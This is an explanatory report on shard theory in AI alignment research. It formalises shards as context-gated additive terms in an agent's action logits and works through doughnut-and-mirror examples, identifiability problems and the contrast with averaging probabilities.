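# Shards as context-gated, additive terms in an agent's action logits

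## What is a shard, and why try to write one as an equation?

Shard theory is an account of how a learning agent, human or artificial, comes to have its values. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, two AI alignment researchers, published it in 2022, mainly as a theory of people. On their account, learning gives an agent many separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active only in some situations, rather than one goal that it pursues everywhere. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone who sees a friend smile. The smile triggers a reward signal in the brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. The person then has an influence that pushes them toward friends in similar circumstances.

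This description suggests a formula because several shards can influence one decision, and something has to combine their influences. The simplest way is to multiply how active each shard is by how much it favours each action, add up the products for each action, and convert the totals into probabilities. We need a few terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where shard theory gets most of its vocabulary, to see how close anyone in the shard theory literature came to writing this down.

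### Policies, rewards and the softmax

A program steering a mouse through a maze chooses an action, such as moving left, at each step. Its context is everything it conditions that choice on, meaning what it observes now and whatever it remembers. Its policy, written π(a|c), gives the probability of each action a in each context c. The environment occasionally returns a reward, a number the designer has set up to track success, such as +1 when the mouse reaches the cheese. The training algorithm responds by adjusting the network's parameters so that whatever came before an unusually good result becomes more probable in similar contexts. Deciding which earlier actions and computations to strengthen is called credit assignment.

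Reward affects the agent only through those adjustments, a point shard theorists rely on heavily. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Leon Lang imagines replacing the reward function with one that never gives any reward. Under some algorithms, the parameters then stop changing, and the agent behaves exactly as before, despite receiving no reward. Beren Millidge's *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022) interprets shards as cached behaviours. On this view, the network stores what worked in the past instead of working out at each step what would earn the most reward.

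A network that chooses among a handful of actions usually doesn't output probabilities directly. Its last layer produces one unrestricted number per action, positive or negative, called a logit. The softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit, which makes every number positive, and divides by the total, which makes them sum to one. With z(a,c) for the logit of action a in context c:

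π(a|c) = exp(z(a,c)) / Σ_b exp(z(b,c))

Suppose the mouse stands at a junction and the logits are 2 for left, 1 for right and 0 for turning back. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which total 11.11, so the mouse goes left with probability 0.67, right with probability 0.24 and back with probability 0.09. If the logit for right rises from 1 to 2, left and right tie at 0.47 each. Turning back falls to 0.06, although its own logit hasn't changed, because its exponential is now divided by a larger total, 15.78. Adding the same number to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies every exponential and the total by the same factor, which cancels.

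### The 2022 definition

Pope and Turner define a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". A reinforcement event is an occasion when reward, through credit assignment, strengthened something in the agent. "Downstream" means that such events gave the computations their present strength, and "contextually activated" means that the computations run only in some situations.

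Pope and Turner's main example is a baby that tastes juice. Sugar sets off reward, and the reward strengthens the computations that were active just before, so the baby tends to go for juice again in similar situations. Those strengthened computations make up the juice-shard. Other shards might push toward toys or an interesting adult, and a baby with all of these could flip back and forth between the adult and the bottle. Since the baby does one thing at a time, the conflicting shards must somehow produce one plan, and Pope and Turner find it useful to picture this as bidding. When the juice-shard is active, it fires in ways that in the past made the baby more likely to carry out plans that led to juice. They describe this as a bid for plans that include juice and perhaps against plans that don't. (Bidding to a planner raises its own problems, discussed later.) They chose the unfamiliar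 word "shard" partly because hardly anyone would list doughnuts among their values, while "doughnut shard" sounds harmless.

This definition identifies a shard by its history. Thomas Kwa, in *Failure modes in a shard theory alignment plan*, instead defines a shard by its function, as a contextually activated circuit responsible for some behaviours. One could apply his definition to a finished network without knowing how it was trained. Jacob Drori, in *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, proposes a more literal version of the historical definition. He would record the parameter updates made by reinforcement learning, train a sparse autoencoder on them (a network that re-expresses each update as a combination of a few recurring directions), and call each recurring direction a shard. He lists reasons this may fail, including that the updates are enormous and may not break down into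 few enough pieces. A model that adds up influences on action needs something closer to Kwa's definition, which describes how a shard affects a choice, regardless of where the shard came from.

### Too vague to be wrong

Lang found a problem with the definition when he tried to derive predictions from it. In his version, shards consist of computations that were useful for steering toward reward in the past. Suppose an agent does something pointless shortly before it does something that earns reward. Credit assignment will probably strengthen both behaviours. The pointless habit is then a learned influence on what the agent does, but by definition it belongs to no shard. Lang concluded that for plain reinforcement-learning agents, "shard" is just a label for some of the agent's internal computations and yields no predictions. He thought the theory did make interesting, falsifiable claims about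 humans.

In a critical summary from December 2022, Lawrence Chan wrote that, as far as he could tell, shard theory made no specific claims about what form the bids take, how much weight each shard has, or how the bids combine into an action. He asked for a formalism and said that even a relatively toy one would help with explaining the ideas and making progress on them.

The complaint came up again in a later online discussion of whether trained agents would seek power. A critic objected that Turner used words like "motivations" without defining them, so nobody could tell whether his claims conflicted with anyone else's. As far as the critic could tell, shards might just be subagents with utility functions that switch on in certain contexts. Turner granted that his hypothesis was informal, but said he had used it to predict that a particular maze-solving network would sometimes go for the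 cheese and sometimes for the top-right corner, which anyone could check. He agreed that shard theory more broadly needed more precision, and said this was why he started the maze project.

The forecast held up reasonably well. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), a regression on three features of the maze predicted with 82.4% accuracy which of the two places the network would reach, compared with 71.4% for always guessing cheese. This is decent evidence that what the network pursues depends on context, but not evidence about how two influences combine when both are active, which Chan had found missing.

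### Two shards with numbers

Garrett Baker's *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* was an early attempt to fill that part in. His starting point was that there was no way to attach numbers to the theory's concepts, which made it hard to prove any shard-theoretic explanation wrong. So he invented an agent with two shards, called Fatman and Littleboy. Fatman spends its bids on actions that it expects to lead to doughnuts, and Littleboy on actions that it expects to lead to being thin. How many bids each has to spend depends on where the agent is:

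| Context | Fatman | Littleboy |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in an adjacent room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

(Baker's prose gives Littleboy slightly more power than Fatman in the unremarkable room, but his table has them equal.)

Baker left open how bids combine when more than one thing is present. If there is a doughnut in the room and another next door, Fatman's bids might add, 10 + 5 = 15, or multiply, which by the table's numbers gives 50. If there is also a mirror in the room, adding gives Fatman 16 and Littleboy 12, a fairly close contest, while multiplying gives Fatman 50 and Littleboy 10. Entries of 1 each contribute a bid when bids add but have no effect when they multiply.

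Baker doubted that either rule would hold exactly. Two doughnuts in one room probably shouldn't count double, and a doughnut next door may matter less once there is one at hand, since it tells the agent little more about which computations will be useful. He didn't know how to calculate the discount and thought the place to start was with experiments. He also wondered whether shards might have access to each other's plans, or even be able to commit to a course of action, as he was certain they do in people, though present-day agents might be too simple for this.

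For the experiments, he sketched a grid where each square holds nothing, a doughnut or a mirror, and an agent that can move in four directions or eat. Eating a doughnut gives a reward of +1 but −10 several steps later, so the better policy is to eat none. Passing up a room with a doughnut in it might earn +0.5. He wasn't confident in these numbers. Ideally, someone would find a reward function that reliably produces a set of shards chosen in advance, and then track how their bidding power changes with training.

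Baker's answer to a reader who asked what could count against such a model is probably more useful than the numbers. His example was the maze, with one shard for going toward the cheese, one for going to the upper right corner, and distance from the cheese as the context. The model fails if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicts what the agent does. It also fails if the only function that works is a list of the agent's move in every situation, because then the shards compress nothing.

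Baker's add-or-multiply question is about how several features of a situation determine the strength of a single shard, called its gate here. A separate rule is needed to combine Fatman's influence on the next move with Littleboy's. Baker describes each shard as having bids and spending them, but gives no rule for turning the bids into a choice. So the features of a room could multiply inside each gate while the two shards' influences still add.

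### Who wrote the sum?

Lang comes nearest. One claim he attributes to shard theorists is that shards are sparsely activated, with each running only when the situation resembles the one in which reinforcement strengthened it. On this account, when a situation activates several shards, their computations are largely independent. Each runs in full and produces large log probabilities for the actions it favours, and in the last layer, he writes, "these are all added together and then softmaxed". (Using log probabilities instead of logits doesn't change a single shard's effect, because the two differ by a constant shared by all actions, which cancels in the softmax.) He marks the claim about adding with a question mark, and his opinion of it begins "I don't know". He thought people should look inside policy networks before speculating further, though he later noted that his account was more specific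 and more falsifiable than Chan's.

Lang refers his readers to Millidge for the details, but Millidge is less definite that shards add. He guesses that training builds loosely coupled circuits, that each becomes active to the degree that the current state resembles states that led to reward, and that they compete by passing through "some kind of normalising nonlinearity such as softmax". He also describes two ways this could be false. A network might do most of its computation on the input side, forming several rival interpretations of the situation and then choosing one action from them. Or every reward might alter the whole network a little, leaving no separable shards to add.

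The evidence Millidge had in 2022 was mixed. In Inception V1, an image classifier, features in the higher layers depend on a great many features below them, so the network looks more like one tangle than a set of separate parts. Researchers had found some fairly separable circuits in transformers, the architecture behind language models, and Millidge thought the design might encourage this because each layer adds its output to a running total. The theory is about networks trained by policy gradients (the family of algorithms that adjusts action probabilities directly), but he knew of almost no studies of the insides of a reasonably large network trained this way.

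Turner has also written of shards influencing logits, and another participant in these discussions described them as circuits feeding an action head, the output layer that a softmax follows. Chan also used a softmax, in a toy example in a footnote, but his model is different. Each shard has a single logit, and the softmax gives the probability that the agent acts on that shard, so only one shard determines each decision. In Lang's version, all the shards influence the same decision at once.

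The following sections study a formula that multiplies a gate g_i(c) by a score s_i(a) for each shard i, sums the products over the shards, and passes the result through a softmax. It is best treated as a reconstruction, because none of these writers sets it out in full. The sum and the softmax come from Lang's sentence, and the gate comes from sparse activation. The formula also assumes that a shard's preferences among actions stay the same wherever it is active and only their strength changes with the context, which none of these writers commits to.

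## What exactly does the additive model say?

In the additive model, the logit of action a in context c is

z(a,c) = b(a) + Σ_i g_i(c)·s_i(a)

where the sum runs over the agent's shards, and a softmax converts the logits into probabilities. The baseline b(a) is the logit an action has when no shard is active. It holds whatever tendencies don't depend on the situation, such as a general inclination to stay put. The gate g_i(c) measures how active shard i is in context c. The score s_i(a) measures how much shard i favours action a, and it is negative for an action the shard opposes. The product of gate and score is the shard's contribution to that action's logit.

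The gate depends only on the context and the score depends only on the action, so a shard's preferences stay fixed while their strength varies with the context.

### A doughnut and a mirror

The doughnut and mirror example in Garrett Baker's *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* illustrates the additive model if we give the shards scores as well as bids. Suppose the agent can eat, leave or wait. The doughnut shard scores these actions 2, 0 and 0, and its gate is 1 when a doughnut is visible and 0 otherwise. The thinness shard scores them −3, 1 and 0, and its gate is 1 when a mirror is visible and 0 otherwise. The baseline is zero for every action.

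| Visible | Logits (eat, leave, wait) | Eat | Leave | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Doughnut only | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Mirror only | −3, 1, 0 | 0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 |
| Both | −1, 1, 0 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

When both are visible, eating gets 2 from the doughnut shard and −3 from the thinness shard, for a total of −1. Leaving gets 1 and waiting gets 0, and the softmax turns these totals into the probabilities in the last row.

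With nothing in view, this agent picks an action at random. A real agent would probably have some default behavior, which the baseline represents. If waiting has a baseline of 1, the agent in an empty room waits with probability 0.58 and takes each of the other actions with probability 0.21. The baseline still applies when a shard is active, so the agent now eats a lone doughnut with probability 0.67 instead of 0.79. One could also treat the baseline as another shard whose gate is always 1. The only reason to write it separately is that shards are supposed to be active only in some contexts.

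### Settings the equation leaves open

The gates in the example are either on or off, but the equation also allows graded ones. Dividing the doughnut shard's bids in Baker's table by ten gives gates of 1 with a doughnut in the room, 0.5 with one next door and 0.1 in an unremarkable room. If "eat" includes going to get the doughnut, the agent then eats with probability 0.79, 0.58 or 0.38, respectively. Graded gates fit Beren Millidge's *ML Interpretation Shard Theory*, which describes circuits that are active to varying degrees. They fit less well with Lang's claim that shards are sparsely activated, because a shard whose gate never falls below 0.1 is always somewhat active.

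Negative gates are best avoided because they would make one shard represent two opposite influences. With a gate of −1, for example, the doughnut shard would lower the logits for eating.

Scores can be positive or negative, because some influences discourage actions. Millidge points to a possible counterpart in the brain. The basal ganglia, a group of structures involved in selecting actions, appear to have separate pathways for exciting and inhibiting particular actions. The sign of a single score doesn't mean much, though, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For example, adding 3 to each of the thinness shard's scores turns −3, 1, 0 into 0, 4, 3 without changing any probability in the table, yet the shard now seems to encourage leaving and waiting instead of opposing eating.

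We have to set this zero point by convention. One option is to set every shard's score for one action to zero, as with waiting here. In *Complete or Sparse*, a paper on when a trained network recovers the hidden variables behind its data, Zhou and Klindt (2026) take the other common option and subtract the average from each variable's scores so that they sum to zero.

Many versions of the softmax also divide the logits by a temperature before exponentiating them. When both the doughnut and the mirror are visible, a temperature of 2 flattens the probabilities to 0.19, 0.51 and 0.31, and a temperature of 0.5 sharpens them to 0.02, 0.87 and 0.12. For a single policy, temperature adds nothing to the additive model, because halving it has the same effect as doubling the baseline and every score. It matters if someone samples from the same network at several temperatures, or has fixed the scale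 of the scores in some other way. This report otherwise uses a temperature of 1. The softmax rule is much older than shard theory. According to *Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model*, Luce derived a rule of this form from axioms about choice in 1959, and McFadden reached it through econometrics in 1974.

### Why the score can't depend freely on the context

Suppose the score could depend on the context too. Take any policy at all, give the agent one shard whose gate is always 1, and set its score for action a in context c to log π(a|c). The softmax exponentiates this, which gives back π(a|c), and divides by the total, which is already 1. One shard now reproduces the policy exactly. (An action with zero probability would need a score of minus infinity, but a large negative number comes as close as anyone likes.)

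In the example, this all-purpose shard would give eating, leaving and waiting scores of −0.24, −2.24 and −2.24 when only the doughnut is visible, and −2.41, −0.41 and −1.41 when both objects are. These scores are the logarithms of the probabilities in the table. We could calculate them whatever the agent did, so saying that it has this shard tells us nothing about the agent.

Holding the scores fixed doesn't solve the problem. With enough shards, each context can have a private one, open only there, whose scores are the log probabilities for that context. This amounts to listing the agent's behaviour in every situation, which Baker had already ruled out as an explanation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) makes a similar point about modelling trained agents with hidden variables. Enough variables will trivially capture any behaviour,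 since one could use all the network's parameters. The paper uses ten variables to describe networks with 4.8 million parameters.

Gates that can take any value cause the same trouble with far fewer shards. Suppose that the agent in the room with both objects eats half the time, and otherwise leaves or waits equally often. The table gives eating a probability of 0.09, so the model looks refuted. But someone determined to save it could declare that in this room the thinness gate is shut and the doughnut gate is at 0.35, which gives the observed probabilities. With three actions, these two shards can match any behaviour whatsoever if the gates are free. (How many shards a policy needs in general comes up later.)

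The model makes a testable prediction in this example because the gates depend only on whether a doughnut or a mirror is visible. The three action probabilities in each room sum to one, so each room supplies two independent numbers and the four rooms supply eight. The model has six adjustable parameters, two for the baseline and two for each shard. The agent's behaviour in the first three rooms determines all six, which fixes the model's prediction for the room with both objects.

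Forbidding the scores to depend on context at all would be too strict for many agents. A mouse that goes for cheese moves left when the cheese is on the left and right when it is on the right, so no fixed score for "left" describes its cheese shard. Redescribing the actions, so that the shard scores "move toward the cheese", is usually better than having a separate shard for each position of the cheese, because the number of shards would grow quickly. The score of a particular move then depends on the context, but only through a rule that the modeller states before seeing what the agent does. Brown and Young do something like this for agents that go to one of two objects in a maze, giving each object a value that depends only on its colour and shape.

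A reader of Baker's post asked whether anything stops people from crediting arbitrary behaviour to a shard, and suggested that shards are supposed to be reasonably far-sighted maximisers of expected utility. The answer was "Basically, yes." This requirement would also restrict the scores, but only loosely until someone specifies each shard's utilities.

### One policy, many sets of shards

Even with these restrictions, an agent's behaviour doesn't determine its shards. For example, the scale of a gate is arbitrary, because a gate of 1 with scores of 2, 0 and 0 gives the same logits as a gate of 10 with scores of 0.2, 0 and 0. Baker gives Fatman 10 bids near a doughnut and Littleboy 10 bids near a mirror, but the two may not be equally strong, since their strength also depends on their scores.

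The point at which a gate counts as closed is also arbitrary, because we can offset a change in it by adjusting the baseline. For example, we can replace the doughnut shard with a no-doughnut shard that has scores of −2, 0 and 0 and is open when no doughnut is visible, and give eating a baseline of 2. Eating then gets 2 from the baseline in a room with a doughnut and 2 − 2 = 0 in a room without one. Every probability is the same as before, but the agent now has a constant urge to eat and a shard that suppresses it when no doughnut is visible.

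The most serious ambiguity comes from blending shards together. Write the gates as a matrix G, with a row for each context and a column for each shard, and the scores as a matrix S, with a row for each shard and a column for each action. If the baseline is zero, or counts as a shard, the table of logits is the matrix product G·S. Now take any invertible matrix M with one row and one column per shard. Since M and its inverse cancel,

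G·S = (G·M)(M⁻¹·S)

So G·M is a new set of gates and M⁻¹·S is a new set of scores, and together they produce exactly the same logits.

In the example, let M have the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1). The doughnut shard's scores stay the same, but its gate changes, so call it the appetite shard. The thinness shard's scores become −5, 1 and 0, so call it the restraint shard. The gates are:

| Visible | Doughnut (2, 0, 0) | Thinness (−3, 1, 0) | Appetite (2, 0, 0) | Restraint (−5, 1, 0) |
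|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mirror only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the room with both objects, the appetite shard contributes 2 × 2 = 4 to eating and the restraint shard contributes −5, for a total of −1, as before. On this account, a mirror makes the agent hungrier but also triggers a stronger resistance to eating. We can't distinguish this account from the original by the agent's behaviour in these rooms.

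*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proves the converse for models in which the probability of an output is proportional to the exponential of the dot product of two vectors, one for the input and one for the output. The additive model has this form, with the gates as the input vector and the scores as the output vector. If two such models give the same probabilities, an invertible matrix turns one model's output vectors into the other's. M therefore accounts for all the ambiguity, as long as no shard is a combination of the others.

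Zhou and Klindt prove a related result for classifiers. They assume that the true labels come from a softmax over hidden variables, and show that the best network with enough dimensions recovers those variables only up to a linear mixture. With too few dimensions, the best network generally distorts them nonlinearly. They tested this with networks of two to ten dimensions on problems that needed eight. Below eight, a nonlinear encoder fitted better than a linear one, and from eight upwards both were nearly perfect. Describing an agent with too few shards would probably produce a similar distortion, with gates that don't correspond to anything in particular.

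The ambiguity matters because accounts that agree on familiar situations can disagree on new ones. Suppose someone has watched the agent only in rooms with exactly one of the two objects. The appetite gate was 1 in all of them, so the observer would naturally guess that it is always 1. In a room with both objects, eating would then have a logit of 2 − 5 = −3 and a probability of 0.01. Under the doughnut and thinness shards, the probability is 0.09.

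Two shards that always have the same gate behave like a single shard. If doughnuts and mirrors had only ever appeared together, for example, nobody could separate the two shards, since one shard with scores of −1, 1 and 0 would produce the same behaviour. Millidge speculates that the early parts of one circuit might help activate another, so that the two become active together and eventually merge.

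### What narrows the choice

The most effective remedy is to fix the gates in advance. If they must be "doughnut visible" and "mirror visible", then G·M has to equal G, so M must be the identity matrix, provided the agent has been in enough different rooms. Behaviour then determines the scores, up to the usual constant. But the modeller can choose the wrong gates. If the agent actually responds to the smell of doughnuts, the fitted scores will blend several influences. The model will probably then also make bad predictions, which can reveal the mistake.

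Requiring only that gates be on or off, without saying when, also helps. This rules out the appetite account, which needs a gate of 2 in the room with both objects. Given behaviour in all four rooms, the only remaining alternatives with two on/off shards and a baseline reverse a gate, as the no-doughnut shard does.

Graded gates allow more possible accounts, and requiring them to be non-negative doesn't exclude the appetite account. A preference for sparse gates, which are closed as often as possible, does count against it. Across the three rooms that contain something, the appetite account has five open gates and the original has four.

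Sparsity alone isn't enough either. The doughnut shard can also be paired with a new shard whose scores are −1, 1 and 0. The new shard explains the room with both objects by itself, and it explains the room with only a mirror when combined with the doughnut shard at a gate of −1. This pair also has four open gates. Requiring gates to be both sparse and non-negative leaves only the doughnut and thinness shards, apart from changes of scale. If doughnuts are usually out of sight, sparsity also favours the doughnut shard over the no-doughnut shard.

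Zhou and Klindt prove something similar for neurons. They assume that there are exactly as many neurons as hidden variables, that activations are non-negative, and that the network with the least total activity is selected from among equally good ones. Each neuron then encodes a single variable. They also assume a fixed variance. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because otherwise shrinking every activation and enlarging every weight that reads it would reduce activity without changing the output. In their simulations, all the networks recovered the variables up to a linear mixture. Only the networks with non-negative outputs, trained on sparse and non-negative data, then separated the variables, and they did so slowly.

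Another of their theorems allows for more hidden variables than the signal has dimensions. It assumes that at most k variables are active at once, and that no two different settings of up to k active variables produce the same signal. The signal then determines which variables are active and how strongly. For shards, the signal is the set of logits, which contains one fewer independent number than there are actions. If an agent has at least as many shards as actions, and two shards can be open at once, the second assumption can hold only if the agent has at least five actions. An agent that can only move up, down, left and right has too few. All of these theorems assume that a softmax over hidden variables generated the labels. They show what someone could recover if the additive model were true of an agent, but they are not evidence that it is true.

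Shard theory itself suggests a different kind of evidence, which is training history. If reinforcement forms shards, a shard's gate should be open in situations like those where the reinforcement happened. Shard theorists have used this to answer the charge that "a shard did it" could explain anything. People will obey cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat, which makes sense if reinforcement taught them to defer in similar situations. It would count against the theory if people became especially deferential around chihuahuas. The appetite account has a similar problem, because its gate for eating is open in front of a mirror when there is no doughnut. The agent's history gives no reason to expect this unless something once rewarded the agent for eating in front of mirrors.

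Brown and Young quantify this kind of reasoning. They trained 298 agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes, some with one goal and some with two in succession. For each agent, they simulate the training in a small model, which produces a value for every colour and shape. All 298 agents share one set of 57 fitted parameters, whereas fitting ten feature values to each agent separately would take 2,980. When they fitted the shared parameters only to agents trained on one goal, the model still predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. This is good evidence that training history can replace many of the free parameters a model would otherwise need. However, these agents were choosing between objects, and the model has no gates that depend on context.

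Even the training history leaves the model's hidden variables partly ambiguous. Stretching them changes how far training on one object raises the value of another, so it changes the predictions. Rotating them, which is one way of blending them, leaves the predictions unchanged. Brown and Young pick one of the many equivalent descriptions by requiring one of their matrices to have only zeros below the diagonal, but this doesn't show that the description they pick is the right one.

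In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*, Jacob Drori proposes looking for recurring patterns in the parameter updates themselves, which would use what happened inside the network during training as well as the resulting behaviour. He is somewhat encouraged by a 2025 finding by Mukherjee and colleagues that reinforcement learning on an already trained language model concentrates updates in few neurons. To save memory, he suggests working with a small part of the network, or training the pattern-finder alongside the agent and keeping only the latest updates. He had not tried any of this when he wrote. If it works, it will produce directions in the network's parameters, and someone will still have to work out when each one is active and which actions it favours.

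## What follows when influences add as logits?

Behaviour doesn't settle which shards an agent has, but under the additive model it does settle how much a mirror changes the odds between any two actions. The odds of eating over waiting are the probability of eating divided by the probability of waiting. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels, so for any two actions a and a′

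π(a|c) / π(a′|c) = exp(b(a) − b(a′)) × Π_i exp(g_i(c)·[s_i(a) − s_i(a′)])

where Π_i multiplies together one factor for each shard. A shard's factor depends only on its own gate and its own scores for the two actions. If the gate is closed, the factor is 1 and the odds don't change. If it is open, the shard multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever other shards are active.

In the doughnut example, the thinness shard adds −3 to the logit for eating and 0 to the logit for waiting. When a mirror activates the shard, the odds of eating rather than waiting fall to about 1/20 (e⁻³) of what they were.

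| Visible | Odds of eating over waiting | Log-odds | Probability of eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Mirror only | 0.05 | −3 | 0.01 |
| Doughnut only | 7.39 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Both | 0.37 | −1 | 0.09 |

The mirror lowers the log-odds of eating by 3 with or without a doughnut. It lowers the probability of eating from 0.33 to 0.01 without a doughnut, and from 0.79 to 0.09 with one. The drop in probability is more than twice as large with a doughnut only because the probability starts higher.

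Relabelling the shards doesn't change the factor by which a mirror multiplies the odds of eating. In the appetite and restraint account of the same agent, a mirror adds 2 to the logit for eating through appetite and −5 through restraint, which again totals −3. A half-open gate halves the contribution to the logit, so the factor becomes its square root. A distant mirror that opened the thinness gate to 0.5 would multiply the odds by e⁻¹·⁵, or about 0.22.

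### Testing for a fixed factor

Write L for the log-odds of eating over waiting. If the mirror has the same effect in both cases, then

(L_both − L_doughnut) − (L_mirror − L_neither) = 0

The double difference here is (−1 − 2) − (−3 − 0) = 0. Any other value would mean that the mirror's effect depends on the doughnut, which is an interaction. The same calculation with probabilities gives −0.38, although nothing in this agent interacts.

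A nonzero double difference can mean that the contributions don't add or that the assumed gates are wrong, and the test can't distinguish the two. Suppose a doughnut distracts the agent, so that the thinness gate opens only to 0.5 when both objects are in view. The log-odds in that room are then 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and the double difference is 1.5. The contributions still add, but the doughnut now affects the mirror's gate.

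The comparison also has to be between two particular actions. Each pair of actions has a fixed factor, but "not eating" combines leaving and waiting, and their mix can change. If the doughnut shard also gave waiting a score of 1, because the agent likes to linger near doughnuts, a mirror would multiply the odds of eating over not eating by 0.027 in an empty room and by 0.034 next to a doughnut.

This kind of independence differs from statistical independence and from having separate origins in training. In a bakery with mirrored walls, doughnuts and mirrors nearly always appear together, so the two gates are strongly correlated, but each shard's factor is the same as before. One rewarding event can strengthen two influences that then add. Two influences with unrelated histories can also end up sharing parts of the network, so that one changes what the other does.

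### Agreement and compromise

Suppose an agent has two actions and a shard that scores them 2 and 0. Alone, this shard gives the first action odds of e² = 7.39, or a probability of 0.88. A second shard with the same scores multiplies the odds by 7.39 again, giving 54.6, or a probability of 0.98. A third raises the probability to 0.998. Many weak shards can therefore affect the choice as much as one strong shard. Five shards that would each choose an action with probability 0.6 on their own together choose it with probability 0.88.

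These figures assume a baseline logit of zero. With any other baseline, the odds for each shard active alone already include the baseline odds, so multiplying them together counts the baseline more than once. For example, if the baseline odds are 2 and each of two shards multiplies them by 3, the odds are 6 with either shard alone and 18 with both, not 36.

When shards disagree, adding can favour an action that neither of them ranks first. Take someone deciding how to spend an evening, with one shard that pushes toward friends and another that pushes toward work:

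| | Party | Café with a friend and a laptop | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend shard's scores | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Work shard's scores | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Probability from the sum | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.21 |

Alone, the friend shard gives the party a probability of 0.71 and the café 0.26, and the work shard gives the library 0.71 and the café 0.26. Together they make the café by far the most likely choice. This depends on both shards scoring the café as a good second choice. If each shard scored it 1, the café's total would be 2 and its probability 0.16. The café is the most likely choice only when its average score across the two shards is above 1.5, half the score each shard gives its top choice.

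### Averaging the probabilities instead

The main rival rule is a mixture, which averages the shards' action probabilities. This is the same as picking a shard at random and letting it alone choose the action. Lee, Kondor and Ngo treat a network as a combination of smaller agents and call the averaging rule a random dictatorship, in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025). With equal weights, the two rules differ considerably on the examples so far:

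| Probability of | Shards separately | Logits added | Probabilities averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action two shards agree on | 0.88 and 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| The café | 0.26 and 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Eating, with doughnut and mirror in view | 0.79 and 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 |

The mixture averages the shards' probabilities, so agreement between shards cannot make an action more probable than the highest probability any one shard gives it. The café is now the least likely of the three evenings, because the party and the library get 0.37 each. A mixture can still favour a compromise, but both shards would have to score the café above about 2.36 for it to become the most likely choice.

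The last row also fails the double-difference test. In a room with no doughnut, the mirror multiplies the odds of eating over waiting by 0.05. Next to a doughnut it multiplies them by 0.29, because the doughnut shard controls the action half the time, and then the mirror has no effect. The double difference is about 1.8. An observer who knows the gates can therefore tell the two rules apart from behaviour in the four rooms.

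Adding the shards' logits and averaging their probabilities can give the same result even when the shards conflict. If one shard scores two actions 2 and 0 and the other scores them 0 and 2, both rules give each action a probability of 0.5. The results differ when the shards differ in strength. With scores of 4 and 0 against 0 and 2, adding gives the first action a probability of 0.88, while averaging gives 0.55. Under averaging, raising a shard's score for an action has almost no effect if that shard alone would already make the action nearly certain, whereas under addition each extra point multiplies the action's odds by e, whatever the shard's score was.

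Lawrence Chan's toy example is a mixture, because its softmax chooses between shards instead of actions. Chan used it to show how a shard could lose influence without weakening. Suppose two shards start with logits of 0, so the agent follows each half the time. If reinforcement raises the first shard's logit to 3 and leaves the second's at 0, the agent follows the second only about 5% of the time.

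The additive model doesn't produce this squeeze. The second shard multiplies the odds by the same factor however strong the first becomes. Its effect may be too small to notice where the first shard has a strong preference, but it still decides between actions that the first shard scores equally. Say the strong shard scores three actions 8, 8 and 0, and the weak one scores them 2, 0 and 0. Adding the scores gives the first action a probability of 0.88 and the second 0.12, so the weak shard breaks the tie. Under Chan's rule with weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the first two actions get 0.51 and 0.48. Chan lists among shard theory's claims that a few strategic shards could gradually take over an agent. Whether they could depends partly on which rule combines the shards.

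Lee and colleagues measure how well a member of a combination does by the expected log probability that the member itself gives to the outcome. They prove that averaging the members' probabilities can't make some members better off without making others worse off than they would be alone. Averaging log probabilities can benefit every member, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes. The evening example illustrates this if both shards now score the café highest, with scores of 2, 3, 0 and 0, 3, 2. Alone, each shard would give the chosen evening an average score of 2.64. Adding the scores raises this to 2.93, because each shard makes the other's worst option less likely, while averaging the probabilities lowers it to 2.41. The result bears on which combinations could be stable if the parts of a network were agents with something to gain, but it isn't evidence that any network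 combines its parts by one rule or the other.

### Adding logits is multiplying probabilities

The exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. So if each shard's contributions go through their own softmax, giving the distribution the shard would produce alone with no baseline, then multiplying these distributions together and rescaling the result to sum to one gives the same policy as adding the logits. In the room with a doughnut and a mirror:

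| | Eat | Leave | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doughnut shard | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Thinness shard | 0.013 | 0.721 | 0.265 |
| Product | 0.010 | 0.077 | 0.028 |
| Rescaled | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.24 |

The last row matches the probabilities from the added logits. A shard whose gate is closed gives every action the same probability, so multiplying by its distribution changes nothing.

Geoffrey Hinton studied this rule as a way of building statistical models and called it a product of experts. *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* (Hinton, 2002) describes it as a process in which each expert draws an outcome independently, and all of them redraw until they agree. The products in the table sum to 0.115, so the doughnut and thinness shards would agree in about one round in nine, usually on leaving. Networks don't choose actions by redrawing, but the picture explains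 why an action needs some support from every active shard, whereas in a mixture it needs support from only one.

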